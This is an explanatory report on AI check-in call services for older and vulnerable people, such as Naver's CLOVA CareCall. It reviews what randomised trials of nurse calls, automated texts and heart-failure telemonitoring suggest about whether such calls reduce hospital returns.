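# What remote monitoring trials predict about AI agents that proactively contact vulnerable people

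## How AI outreach calls and remote monitoring work

An outreach agent is an AI system that contacts people, usually by phone, when they have not asked for it. Most of the agents discussed here make check-in calls to ask about a person's health or safety. Hospitals, clinics and local governments aim these calls mainly at vulnerable people, meaning those who face a higher risk of harm and are less able to seek help, for example because of illness, frailty, isolation or cognitive impairment. If an answer suggests trouble, the agent alerts someone who can act.

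Nurses have phoned patients after discharge for decades. Health services have also long used remote monitoring, which collects symptoms or measurements from people at home so that a care team can act on them. It uses automated phone lines, scales, blood-pressure cuffs or motion sensors. Researchers have tested these older services in many large trials, and a good number found no fall in hospital admissions. An AI service replaces the nurse's voice or the keypad menu but keeps most of the rest, including the staff who have to respond, so the old trials are the closest thing to a forecast of what the new services will achieve.

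### A working example: CLOVA CareCall

The South Korean internet company Naver runs one of the largest services of this kind, CLOVA CareCall, through its cloud business. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Naver Cloud staff, describes how it works. An employee of a public institution registers a person on a website, and the system then phones that person at regular intervals to ask about meals, sleep, health, exercise and going out. Calls last about a minute and a half on average. Software sorts each answer into "yes" or "no" and compiles a report for the institution's staff. If nobody picks up, the system retries up to three times within a set window, then marks the call "not received" and reports it for follow-up.

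The agent speaks slowly and uses simple words. Since August 2022, it has been able to refer to earlier conversations. It works only for people who can hold a basic spoken exchange, which leaves out some of those at greatest risk.

CareCall began in March 2020 as a COVID-19 line that asked about fever. Welfare officials then told Naver that they had too few staff to phone all the isolated older people, according to The Star's *They said AI saved me* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story that calls the service by its nickname, Talking Buddy. Naver rebuilt CareCall around a large language model in late 2021. Each local government decides how to use it. The Seoul district of Dongdaemun chose calls only twice a month and paired them with an app that raises an alarm if someone stops using or charging their phone, according to Asia Economy's *Dongdaemun-gu to Launch AI-Based "Anbu Confirmation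 All Care Service" in June*.

According to Asia Economy's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*, CareCall had 30,000 users in 128 cities, counties and districts by August 2024, twice as many users as a year before. Kang and colleagues report 140 institutions and about 30,000 users for March 2025. The Star gives only "tens of thousands" of users for May 2026.

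The Star also describes a call in which an older person mentioned discomfort from a fractured rib, and the words "pain around the chest" appeared in red on a social worker's screen. After such an alert, the social worker reviews the transcript and audio, phones the person, and, if necessary, asks local officials to step in.

### Other services of the same kind

Some Korean programmes use home sensors or smartphones to watch for signs of trouble. Busan Metropolitan City (2026) is expanding a scheme to 750 single-person households. Sensors track sleep and activity around the clock, and welfare professionals call once a week. Chungju uses only smartphones. If a phone lies unused for too long, the system sends an automated message, followed by a phone call if needed, and a 24-hour control room can send help (소, *충주시, 9월부터 AI로 24시간 어르신 돌봄 서비스*, 2026). The largest of these schemes is national.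 In November 2026 the security company KT Telecop began running an AI-based emergency service for about 100,000 households of older people living alone and disabled people, according to Edaily's *KT텔레캅, 769억 규모 사업 수주..독거노인·장애인 10만 가구 돌본다* (2026).

AI outreach in Europe is at the pilot stage. ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) describes PALOMA, which Madrid's city council uses to phone people over 75 who live alone and check for loneliness and social needs, and Aapo, a Finnish agent that chats with older people about everyday life and memories.

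In medicine, AI outreach calls are mainly used to ask patients about symptoms, medicines and follow-up appointments after discharge, and to check regularly on people with chronic illnesses. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, add outreach for cancer screening and vaccination, and calls to older people during heat waves. They rate scheduling and billing as low risk, reminders and preventive outreach as moderate, and medical advice and triage as high. A check-in call that resembles a reminder involves triage if the agent has to judge whether an answer is worrying.

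US practices already use outbound agents heavily at the low and moderate end. More than 1,000 providers use an agent from the start-up Assort Health to rebook appointments, chase referrals, offer flu shots and collect payments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Assort Health rolls out outbound AI agent for personalized patient outreach*. An orthopaedic group in Boston used the agent to rebook 53% of its patients after a snowstorm closed its offices.

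### The chain from call to benefit

For a check-in call to do any good to someone in trouble, six things have to happen in order:

1. The call reaches the person.
2. The person tells the truth about how they are.
3. The system flags the call, meaning that it marks the call as one that may need action.
4. The flag leads to escalation: the case passes to a person or service able to act.
5. That person or service responds in time.
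6. The response helps, and helps more than whatever would have happened anyway.

Chung Yun-hee's case, reported by The Star, shows all six. Chung, now 77, was vomiting in her bathroom in late 2024 when CareCall rang. She managed a few words and hung up. The system alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for an acute hernia. The timing was partly luck. If a problem starts at a random moment, the next call comes nearly two days later on average when calls are twice a week, and about a week later when they are twice a month.

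A break at any link cancels the benefit, however well the others work. The chance that a person in trouble benefits is the product of six probabilities, each one taken on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(benefit) = P(reached) × P(truthful) × P(flagged) × P(escalated) × P(response in time) × P(response helps)

If each of the six links holds 90% of the time, the whole chain holds about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Real chains are probably more uneven. As an invented example, suppose calls reach 90% of people in trouble, 90% of those reached answer truthfully, the system flags 80% of those, and 90% of flags are escalated. If 30% of escalations then get a timely response and half of those responses help, about 9 in 100 people in trouble benefit. Raising detection from 80% to 95%, as a better AI model might, lifts that to about 10 in 100. Doubling the share of timely responses lifts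 it to 17 or 18. Buyers who compare products on how well they detect trouble may therefore be focusing on a link that wasn't limiting the programme.

The early links can fail in ordinary ways. Madrid's pilot made more than 5,000 calls and completed more than 2,000 conversations, roughly two for every five calls, though some calls may have been repeat attempts to reach the same person. A loud television can confuse CareCall. Sensors avoid the first two links because nobody has to answer a call or be candid. Services such as CareCall partly make up for failures at the first link by treating an unanswered call as a warning. Neither approach helps with the last two links.

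### How often a flag is right

Three numbers describe how accurate the system's flags are. Sensitivity is the share of people in trouble whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people not in trouble whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that turn out to be real trouble, which is what the staff who answer the flags notice day to day.

Suppose an agent calls 1,000 people, 20 of whom are in trouble, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

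| | In trouble | Not in trouble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The agent catches 18 of the 20 people in trouble. It also flags 49 people who are fine, so 18 of its 67 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 27%. If only 2 of the 1,000 had been in trouble, the same agent would have raised about 50 false flags, and its positive predictive value would have been about 4%. The agent performs equally well in both cases, but trouble is rarer in the second, and most people are all right on most days. A buyer therefore can't learn much from a vendor's claim of "95% accurate" without knowing how common trouble is among the people on the list.

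False alarms often come from ordinary speech. A supervisor of the service in Gyeonggi province told The Star that when older people say they are so weak they are ready to die, they often don't mean it literally, and that staff who call back often find them cheerful.

### What a randomised trial can show

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to the service or to usual care, and compare the two groups later. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the service, including things nobody measured. For example, researchers at Seoul National University enrolled 400 people through four welfare centres and used a computer-generated random sequence to decide who would get AI calls twice a week for 12 weeks on top of usual care, according to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN public registry, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service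 for older adults* (2025).

Studies without a control group can be badly misleading, because people tend to enter these services at a bad moment and many would improve without them. Kang and colleagues saw depression scores fall among 80 people with dementia over 31 weeks of calls, but they had no control group and list that as a limitation.

Comparing places that bought the service with places that did not can also mislead. Naver (2026) published a Yonsei University study that matched 43 districts using CareCall with 43 that did not. Emergency room visits by people aged 60 and over fell by 9.2% in the CareCall districts relative to the others. But even in 2024, after the study's data end, CareCall had about 30,000 users in a country with more than ten million people over 65. If all of those users had stopped going to emergency rooms, visits across whole districts could hardly have fallen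 by 9%, so something else must account for most of the gap. The study also reported a 44.2% smaller rise in solitary deaths where CareCall was in use, but that result comes from comparing two provinces with two others.

Trials of monitoring usually count hospital admissions or readmissions, which are new stays generally within 30 or 180 days of discharge. Admissions are expensive, common enough among sick people for a trial to detect a change, and recorded by hospitals whether or not the patient answers a survey. They also don't depend on how participants feel about the service, whereas the Korean trial's main outcome is a loneliness questionnaire. That trial's registry entry calls it double-blind, but participants who get calls twice a week know which group they are in. However, some admissions help the patient, and a trial that counts admissions would count Chung's emergency surgery against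 CareCall.

A trial has a null result when it finds no statistically clear difference. This can mean that the service does nothing or that the trial was too small to tell, and the confidence interval distinguishes the two. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. Readers treat it as the range of effects consistent with the data.

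In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 people in each group, 200 people in usual care and 190 in the monitored group return to hospital. The readmission rate is one percentage point lower with monitoring, but the confidence interval runs from about 4.5 points lower to 2.5 points higher, so the trial can't rule out a large benefit or a real harm. If the trial instead had 10,000 people in each group, with 2,000 and 1,990 readmissions, the interval would run from about 1.2 points lower to 1.0 higher. Both results are null, but the larger trial rules out a benefit greater than 1.2 points, so monitoring would not be worth funding for a commissioner who needs a three-point reduction to cover the cost.

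The chain helps explain why null results are so common. If 200 of every 1,000 people would be readmitted without the calls, and the calls prevent 9% of those readmissions, the total falls by 18 per 1,000, or 1.8 percentage points. The smaller trial would usually fail to detect an effect of that size.

### Who reviews the calls

Human review means a person listens to a call, or reads its transcript or summary, and can change what happens next. Outreach services arrange it in three ways.

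Some programs have a person review every call. In the island province of Jeju, an AI caller phones older people twice a week and dedicated staff monitor the conversations, according to Smart City Korea (2024). Other programs have a person review only flagged calls, as in Madrid, where municipal professionals look at the cases that seem to need attention. The Star reports that social workers monitor all CareCall interactions, but that red alerts prompt them to check the transcript and audio. Which group CareCall belongs to therefore depends largely on whether local staff read the routine reports.

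Listening to every call takes far more staff time than listening only to the flagged ones. In the example above, 1,000 calls of a minute and a half make 25 hours of audio, and the 67 flagged calls make under two. ICT&health estimates that a daily five-minute call by people to every Dutch resident over 65 would take roughly 63,000 full-time workers, and offers this as the economic case for AI callers. A programme loses most of that saving if staff listen to every call in full, though reading summaries is much quicker. If staff open only the flagged calls, they miss the two people in trouble whom the agent failed to flag.

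In the third arrangement, no person reviews any call. Appointment agents come closest to this. Fierce Healthcare describes staff at the Boston practice working from a list of who has rebooked and who still needs a call, but doesn't mention anyone checking the conversations. A mistake there usually means a missed appointment. Unreviewed systems can also summon emergency help. Jeju also gives older people AI speakers that connect to 119, the Korean emergency number, when they detect a phrase such as "help me", so the first person to learn of the problem is whoever answers at 119.

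## Deciding what the calls are for: evidence from follow-up phone calls by nurses and by AI

Whoever commissions a calling service must first decide what the calls should achieve, because that determines whom to call, what to ask, which staff must be available and which outcome to measure after a year. Calls after discharge are usually meant to reduce returns to hospital, but studies have found that they work better for more modest goals, such as getting people to their appointments.

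### One nurse call after discharge

Nurses at Fraser Health, a public health authority with 12 hospitals in British Columbia, phone patients about 48 hours after they go home. They ask about symptoms, medicines, follow-up appointments and help at home, and have patients explain the discharge plan in their own words. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* (Du, Anada and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,911 people on the nurses' call list with 3,180 who got no call.

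In the week after the call, 9.3% of the call group went to an emergency department, against 11.9% of the others. By 30 days the gap had narrowed, with rates of 19.4% and 20.6%. Readmission rates were nearly the same, at 6.6% and 6.7%. After adjustment for age, sex, risk score and other factors, emergency visits were 28% lower in the call group in the first week and 12% lower over 30 days, and both differences were statistically significant.

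The whole reduction in emergency visits came in the first week. Counting every visit, the call group made about 4 fewer per 100 people than the comparison group in those seven days, and about 3 fewer over the full 30 days. Some calls may have postponed a visit rather than prevented it.

The trial is also weaker than its size suggests, because assignment was only partly random. Each morning a research assistant used a spreadsheet's random-number function to choose up to 70 people for the nurses to call, and put everyone else in the comparison group. On days with fewer than 70 eligible patients, all of them went on the call list. On days when nurses were scarce, more people went into the comparison group. A patient's chance of being called therefore depended partly on the day. In the call group, 34% had gone home at a weekend, against 22% of the comparison group. The health authority registered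 the trial in September 2025, three years after it ended, so the registration can't show what the researchers had planned to measure.

The nurses completed calls with only 1,752 people, 45% of their list, and the rest got a voicemail at most. If the conversations caused the first-week gain, they must have cut emergency visits by almost half among the people who spoke to a nurse. But these people did no better than the rest of the list, even though people who answer the phone tend to be in better shape already. Du and colleagues suggest that the programme may have improved follow-up across the whole health system. The same pattern would also appear if the study's groups had differed from the start.

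*Telephone follow-up to reduce unplanned hospital returns for older ED patients* (van Loon-van Gaalen, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021), a study in The Hague, used a tougher comparison to separate the effect of what was said in a follow-up call from the effect of being called at all. In odd-numbered months, emergency nurses phoned patients aged 70 and over within 24 hours of discharge, went through their instructions and arranged help where needed, such as a delivery of medicines. In even-numbered months, staff phoned with a short satisfaction survey instead. Of the 3,175 participants, 16% of the follow-up group had an unplanned emergency visit or admission within 30 days, compared with 14% of the survey group.

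The confidence interval around that difference runs from about half a percentage point fewer returns to about four points more. The researchers had chosen three points as the smallest difference that would matter clinically, so the trial rules out a benefit that large, even though one of the two emergency departments closed and stopped the trial at 77% of its planned size. Assigning patients by month is cruder than assigning them at random, and only about a third of eligible patients took part, because nurses were too busy to call many of them and couldn't reach many others. Despite these weaknesses, the researchers advise hospitals not to introduce such calls as a way of reducing returns.

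In a trial published in 2018, Kevin Biese and colleagues made much the same comparison at an American academic hospital. A nurse phoned 2,000 discharged emergency patients aged 65 and over, either to look for problems and review instructions or to run a satisfaction survey. In each group, 80.8% had a doctor's appointment within 30 days and about 15.5% had trouble getting their medicines. In their earlier trial of 120 people, 54% of those who got the follow-up call had an appointment within five days, against 37% of those who got no call, but the nurse had booked some of those appointments during the calls. Both sets of figures come from a systematic review by van Loon-van Gaalen, van Winsen and colleagues (2021), *The effect of a telephone follow-up call for older patients*. The reviewers searched the literature up to December 2019, screened 748 records and found only these two trials good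 enough to include.

*Do Post Discharge Phone Calls Improve Care Transitions?* (Soong, Kurabi and colleagues, 2014) tested calls by non-clinical staff in Toronto, who phoned medical patients within three days of discharge and passed any clinical worry to the hospital team. The main measure was a score out of 100 for how well the move from hospital to home had gone. Patients who were called scored 1.9 points higher, but the scale's author considers 5 to 7 points the smallest change that matters. The trial also randomised four medical teams rather than individual patients, so randomisation could do little to balance the groups. When the researchers reanalysed the data with a different statistical model, the difference was no longer clear.

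Mette Elkjær and colleagues randomised 137 emergency patients aged 50 and over in Esbjerg, Denmark. Average satisfaction with the discharge was 4.0 out of 5 in both groups, according to their abstract in *Meeting abstracts from the 7th Danish Emergency Medicine Conference* (2017).

The table sets out hospital use in the five trials. All but the Esbjerg figures cover 30 days.

| Setting | People | Comparison group received | Returns to hospital, called v comparison group |
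|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser Health, Canada | 7,091 | No call | Emergency visit 19.4% v 20.6%; readmission 6.6% v 6.7% |
| The Hague | 3,175 | Survey call | Unplanned emergency visit or admission 16% v 14% |
| United States (Biese, 2018) | 2,000 | Survey call | Emergency visit 12.2% v 12.5%; admission 9.0% v 7.4% |
| Toronto | 328 | No call | Emergency visit 21% v 18%; readmission 14% v 12% |
| Esbjerg | 137 | No call | 12 readmissions among 63 people v 11 among 74 |

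In every trial except Fraser Health's, the group that received calls had slightly more hospital stays or returns than the comparison group. Each of those differences could easily be due to chance, but the calls could also plausibly have caused them, since the nurses in The Hague told anyone with serious symptoms to see their GP or come back to the emergency department.

### Why one call has so little to prevent

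To find out why older people come back, the Dutch team read the records of the 222 people in the survey group who had made an unplanned return to the emergency department (van Loon-van Gaalen, Voshol and colleagues, 2023, *Frequencies and reasons for unplanned emergency department return visits by older adults*). Only 31 of them (14%) had come back for reasons such as worry about their health or failure to follow instructions, which a reassuring phone call could fix. Another 95 (43%) came back because the original illness had persisted, recurred or got worse, and 76 (34%) had a new complaint. The two doctors who sorted the cases agreed only moderately before discussing them, so the split is approximate.

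At most, a call of this kind could have prevented all 31 of those returns, which would have lowered the share of people coming back from 13.4% to 11.5%. Preventing half of them would have lowered it by less than one percentage point, and a trial would need roughly 20,000 people in each group to detect a difference that small reliably.

Calls could also, in principle, prevent visits by patients whose illness is getting worse, because those patients might get treated earlier. But a caller who can only explain and reassure can't provide that treatment.

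### Calls by someone who can change the treatment

Kaiser Permanente, a US organisation that both insures and treats patients, tested calls from staff with more authority to act. *The Heart Failure Readmission Intervention by Variable Early Follow-up (THRIVE) Study* (Lee, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) randomised 2,091 people going home after a hospital stay for heart failure. One group's first follow-up was a phone appointment with a nurse or pharmacist, who could adjust doses, order blood tests and book an urgent clinic visit under a doctor's supervision. The other group's first follow-up was a clinic visit with a doctor.

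Within a week, 92% of the phone group had completed some follow-up, compared with 79% of the clinic group, but only 48% of the phone group had been to a clinic, compared with 77%. Readmissions within 30 days for any cause were 18.8% in the phone group and 20.6% in the clinic group, and deaths were 4.0% and 4.6%. Neither difference was statistically clear. The interval for the difference in readmissions runs from about five percentage points fewer in the phone group to about one and a half points more.

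THRIVE had no group without follow-up, so it can't show whether calls prevent readmissions. It does support the narrower goal of replacing clinic visits. Phone appointments with staff who can treat patients may replace many of those visits, with no harm to patients that a trial of this size could detect.

AI can support such staff without making the call itself. *Design and Architecture of a Generative AI-Supported Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT* (Navarese, 2026) describes the system used in a randomised pilot, ASSIST-HF SIRIO. (GDMT is guideline-directed medical therapy, the standard set of heart-failure drugs, whose doses doctors raise in steps.) Sixty patients with newly diagnosed heart failure got either usual care from doctors and nurses or fortnightly sessions in which non-medical staff followed an AI assistant's guidance. After 12 weeks, the AI-guided group was further along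 with every class of drug. The pilot was too small and short to show whether the sessions affected hospital stays.

Programmes that combine calls with other support have sometimes reported large falls in readmissions. *Effectiveness of interventions utilising telephone follow up in reducing hospital readmission* (Jayakody, Bryant and colleagues, 2016) reviewed ten studies of people with chronic heart, lung or vascular disease, and five reported fewer readmissions within 30 days. In one of those five, 6% of patients were readmitted, against 22% with standard care. That programme combined a single phone call with teaching before discharge, sessions with a dietitian and a physiotherapist, and between 6 and 20 home visits. None of the ten studies tested calls alone, and all five that reported fewer readmissions also gave patients support before they left hospital. The only randomised trial among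 the ten, which had by far the soundest design, found no reduction.

A vendor who cites such programmes as evidence for an outreach agent is therefore claiming the results of home visits for a product that only makes phone calls.

### Automated texts: an early success that did not hold

Text messages are the cheapest way to check on people after discharge, and the research on them should make buyers careful with promising pilots. One study compared patients of a Pennsylvania primary care practice that sent automated texts after a hospital stay with patients of another practice. The odds of readmission were 55% lower in the practice that sent texts (confidence interval 14% to 77% lower), according to I.M. Matters' *Automated texting after hospital stay associated with fewer returns to hospital* (2022). The study was not randomized, though, and it took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when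 hospital use was changing for many other reasons.

Bressman, Long and colleagues then randomised patients to the programme in *Automated Text Message-Based Program and Use of Acute Health Care Resources*. The programme passed cases to clinical staff when a patient needed help. Readmissions had appeared to halve in the team's earlier study, but in the randomised trial the texts did not reduce emergency visits or readmissions in the 30 days after discharge, according to mHealthIntelligence's *Text-based virtual care program did not improve post-discharge outcomes*. Most published results for AI callers come from studies more like the earlier one than the randomised trial.

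### Calls made by AI

CHAT-AF, a randomised trial of AI calls after discharge at Westmead Hospital in Sydney, enrolled people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which planned seven automated calls over six months. The software recognised speech, asked about symptoms, general health and medicines, and chose its next line from a decision tree. If an answer was worrying, a researcher phoned the patient within 24 to 48 hours and arranged clinical follow-up if necessary. The calls date from 2021, so the trial doesn't measure how well today's language models hold a conversation, but it does test the arrangement around the calls, which hasn't changed much.

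The researchers wanted 385 participants and recruited 103, of whom 82 were to receive the calls. In July 2021 another company bought the supplier, and the automated calls stopped. The team sent the remaining questions as online surveys by text and email, looked for a replacement supplier, found none and ended the trial. They couldn't obtain a technical description of the software they were testing. A commissioner signing a contract for check-in calls should settle in advance who will take over the calls if the supplier is sold, because vulnerable people may have come to rely on them.

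The main outcome was a quality-of-life score out of 100. The call group scored 2.1 points better, with a confidence interval from 7.8 points worse to 12.0 points better. The trial's planners had hoped to detect a 7-point difference. Since the interval includes both a benefit and a harm of that size, a buyer can learn almost nothing from this null result, unlike the Dutch one.

Trivedi and colleagues also point out that scores rose significantly in the call group, from 69.9 to 79.9, but not in the control group. The control group's average rose too, from 70.3 to 74.9, but only 18 people in it answered the final questionnaire, too few to distinguish a rise of that size from chance.

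Completion fell over the months, from 76% of first contacts to 47% of seventh contacts. People completed 67% of the AI calls and 53% of the surveys that replaced them, which the researchers take as a sign that people prefer a conversation. But the surveys mostly came later, when interest was fading anyway. People who finished a contact rated it useful 88% of the time, but that figure leaves out those who had given up. The team is now running a larger trial at several hospitals.

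Patients kept up far better with calls from a second AI service. *Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure*, a 2026 pilot study, followed 86 outpatients whom an AI system phoned every week for a year to collect symptoms and vital signs, and 40 who received usual care. Patients completed 3,919 of 4,272 scheduled calls, or 92%. The calls produced 1,962 flags, about one for every two completed calls. Specialist nurses reviewed the flags and acted on 648. Most actions were phone calls from a nurse, and about 50 were changes to medication, roughly one for every 77 completed calls. The nurses spent 2.4 minutes per patient per week on this work, or about three and a half hours a week for all 86 patients.

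These figures are good evidence that such a service can run. The pilot also reports health outcomes, but these are much weaker evidence than they look, for several reasons. The rate of death or hospital admission for heart failure was 61% lower in the group that got the calls, and 1.2% of that group died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 10.0% of the usual-care group.

The patients were not randomised. People who agree to a weekly call for a year and keep it up may well be fitter or better organised than people who don't, and that difference alone could produce fewer deaths. The percentages for cardiovascular death also rest on very few cases, one person out of 86 and four out of 40. If one of those four deaths had fallen in the other group, the figures would have been 2.3% and 7.5%, and the difference would no longer have been statistically clear. The confidence interval for death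 or admission runs from 84% lower to 4% lower, so it barely excludes no effect. These outcomes were exploratory and several were tested, which makes it likelier that one would look impressive by luck. The fall in heart-failure admissions, taken alone, was not statistically clear.

Some 50 medication changes and a few hundred nurse calls also seem unlikely to have cut deaths and admissions by more than half, since two far larger randomised trials of remote monitoring in heart failure, Tele-HF and BEAT-HF, found no fall in readmissions. The pilot paper recommends randomised trials. Until their results are available, a buyer can use the pilot to estimate call completion and nurse workload, but should leave its survival figures out of the business case.

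### Tasks that a call can finish by itself

Calls do better when the task is small and can be finished during the call. Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, asked 186 patients why they had missed an appointment, and the most common answer, from 22%, was that they hadn't known they had one. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Penn Medicine then used a statistical model to identify patients likely to miss an appointment and added an automated call to their usual text reminder. The call used a recorded menu, not conversational AI, and offered to confirm, cancel or reschedule the appointment.

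The team randomised 59,994 high-risk patients over four weeks in 2024. In the group that got the extra call, 9.6% missed their appointment, compared with 11.3% of those who got only texts. The calls prevented one missed appointment for about every 59 people called. The effect was greatest among the patients most likely to miss an appointment. Penn then adopted the calls for all its high-risk patients, and the improvement held for six months in more than 244,000 of them.

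A reminder call can help in fewer steps than a check-in call. The patient doesn't have to admit anything, the software doesn't have to judge anything, and no nurse has to call back. The problem is also common, and the call gives many patients exactly what they lacked. Reminders are cheap enough to test on 60,000 people, so a trial can clearly detect a gain of only 1.7 percentage points.

Collecting a measurement is a similar task. HealthDay's *Voice-Based AI Enables Collection of BP Measurements at Home* (2025) covers a presentation to an American Heart Association meeting by researchers from Emory University and the company Guidehealth. They used AI voice agents, among other methods, to contact 2,000 patients whose records lacked an acceptable blood-pressure reading. The agent asked for a recent reading or had the patient take one during the call. The reading went into the patient's record,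 and a clinician reviewed it. The purpose was partly administrative, because US insurance plans for older people earn quality ratings that depend on such readings. A service like this should be judged on how many accurate readings it collects, not on whether blood pressure falls, because that also requires someone to act on the readings.

AI calls may also help with repeated tasks that follow a clear rule. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes reported their insulin use and morning blood sugar to a voice AI almost every day for about four months. They took their insulin more reliably and had better-controlled blood sugar than the comparison group. The AI dealt only with this subject, and each answer was directly relevant to the next dose.

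### Company as the goal

Some services call people mainly to keep them company, and the evidence is encouraging when the callers are human. In a 2021 randomised trial by Maninder Kahlon and colleagues, briefly trained lay callers phoned clients of a Texas meal-delivery programme for four weeks. Loneliness fell more among the people they called than among those who got no calls. The Dutch emergency researchers, whose own calls did not reduce hospital returns, cite an Australian feasibility study in which peer supporters phoned older people after an emergency visit. The people called showed signs of less loneliness and fewer depressive symptoms.

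The callers in these studies were human, so the results don't show whether a machine's call has the same effect. The Seoul National University trial of AI care calls should help answer that. According to its ISRCTN entry, the calls run on a language-model service from the telecoms company SK Telecom, and in each call the agent asks one to three questions from eight topics, including meals, sleep, mood and social contact. Participants can talk about other things, but the agent's instructions are to steer them back to health and wellbeing.

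Both groups in the trial continue to receive home visits and phone checks from care staff. The trial will therefore show what AI calls add to human contact, but will provide little evidence about what happens when a council replaces that contact with AI calls. The researchers are also measuring care workers' workload and burnout, which matters to a council that hopes the calls will relieve its staff. Data collection was due to finish in March 2026, and the registry gives March 2027 as the intended publication date.

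Whether patients like the calls is a weaker test than whether the calls reduce loneliness. Fraser Health surveyed patients who had been called, and 96% of the 80 who responded considered the calls a valuable service, but only 30% of those invited responded. In the Danish trial, both groups were asked the same question about their discharge, and the patients who had been called were no more satisfied than the rest.

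### What a service can honestly promise

A service that sends reminders, books appointments or collects readings can promise those things and quantify them. It can also promise to replace some clinic visits if its callers can adjust treatment, a clinician supervises, and an urgent appointment is available when a call reveals a serious problem.

Buyers of a check-in service for people who live alone usually want safety, and the trials offer little evidence on that. The service can still promise a call on stated days, a named team that learns of every unanswered or worrying call, and a time limit for that team to respond. A manager can check all of these every month. Nurses found at least one gap in understanding or follow-up care in 40% of Fraser Health's completed calls, so a post-discharge service staffed by nurses can reasonably promise to look for such gaps and deal with them. An AI service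 would have to show that it finds them too. Unless people make the calls, a service should not promise to reduce loneliness until the Korean result or a similar one is available.

A call program is better off not promising fewer hospital admissions. Anyone budgeting for savings from prevented returns can use the range from the Dutch trial. For every 1,000 older people called once after an emergency visit, the best case is about 5 fewer returning to hospital within a month, and the worst is about 40 more.

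## Deciding whether to monitor every day: why several large trials found no benefit, and some found harm

One call after discharge can't catch trouble that begins the following week, so the natural remedy is to ask every day and act on the first worrying answer. Hospitals tested this idea long before AI callers existed, mostly in heart failure, because patients often have warning signs before they need admission. When the heart pumps poorly, the body retains fluid, so a patient may gain weight and become breathless over several days. In principle, a nurse who learns of these changes early can arrange a higher dose of a diuretic, a drug that clears the fluid.

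### Tele-HF: a daily automated call

*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports the closest precedent for an outreach agent. The trial, Tele-HF, ran at 33 cardiology practices across the United States and enrolled 1,653 people who had left hospital within the previous 30 days. Half received usual care, and the other half had to phone an automated toll-free line every day for six months.

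A recorded voice asked about general health and heart-failure symptoms, and patients answered on the phone keypad. They could hang up but couldn't skip a question, and they usually entered that morning's weight last, according to *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure*. The system automatically flagged certain answers. Staff at each practice reviewed the results every weekday except holidays, and the protocol required them to contact every flagged patient and record what they did. Every two or three weeks, a team at Yale checked those records and followed up with any practice that had left a flag unexplained.

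The trial gave daily calls a good chance to show a benefit, with more support than most ordinary programmes get. The researchers chose enthusiastic practices, paid them to take part, and gave scales and phones to patients who needed them. Anyone who missed two days got an automated reminder, then a call from staff. Usual care involved no contact unless the patient asked for it, as the first author, Sarwat Chaudhry, explained in CardioExchange's *"Phone It In" Heart-Failure Monitoring Offers No Advantage Over Usual Care* (2010).

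After 180 days, 52.3% of the monitored patients had died or been readmitted to hospital, compared with 51.5% of the others. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.0 percentage points better with monitoring to 5.6 points worse. The trial was designed to detect a relative fall of 15%, or about 7.5 points, and the interval rules that out. Even if the true benefit were 4.0 points, a practice would have to monitor 25 people daily for half a year to keep one of them from dying or being readmitted. The calls didn't help any subgroup by age, sex, race or severity of illness, and practices that had enrolled 100 or more patients did no better than the rest.

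The system raised 29,163 flags, with a median of 21 per patient and a mean of about 35, because some patients had a great many. At that rate, a practice following 25 patients at once would have about seven flags to deal with every working day. The monitored group had at least 809 readmissions, so even if a useful warning had come before every one, staff would have had to pick it out from about 35 other flags.

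Nobody knows how often a flag in Tele-HF changed a patient's treatment. Chaudhry told CardioExchange that cardiologists adjusted medicines, talked to patients about their diet and arranged office visits, but the practices didn't record these decisions systematically. So we can't tell whether the questions failed to identify patients who were getting worse, or whether staff identified them but couldn't do enough. Anyone running an AI service should record the action taken on each flag from the first day, in a form that a computer can count.

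About 14% of the monitored patients never phoned in. Among those who did, the share calling at least three times a week fell from 90.2% in the first week to 55.1% in the last, which is about 47% of everyone assigned to monitoring. An outreach agent removes one obstacle, because the patient only has to pick up. In the AI heart-failure pilot described earlier, patients completed 92% of weekly calls over a year. But completing more calls only helps if the calls benefit the patients who complete them, and the later trials give little reason to assume they do.

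Chaudhry and colleagues feared most that patients with an urgent problem would wait, believing that their answers would alert a clinician at once. An answer entered on a Friday evening could go unread until Monday. They told patients to contact their doctors directly about anything urgent, and they recorded no adverse events. Deaths in the two groups were almost equal, at 92 and 94, although the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 2.8 percentage points.

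### Why the earlier evidence looked so much better

Chaudhry and colleagues report that readmissions fell by 44 percentage points in their research group's earlier small trial at one hospital. They suspected that this result depended on the highly skilled and motivated nurse who ran the programme, so they tested whether an automated system could do the same job in ordinary practices.

A 2010 Cochrane review that pooled earlier trials had also been encouraging. It estimated that telemonitoring cut deaths by 44% and heart-failure admissions by 21%. Many of the trials were small, and their quality varied. Small trials give erratic results, and researchers and journals are more likely to publish the favourable ones. This publication bias makes an average of the published trials exaggerate the benefit.

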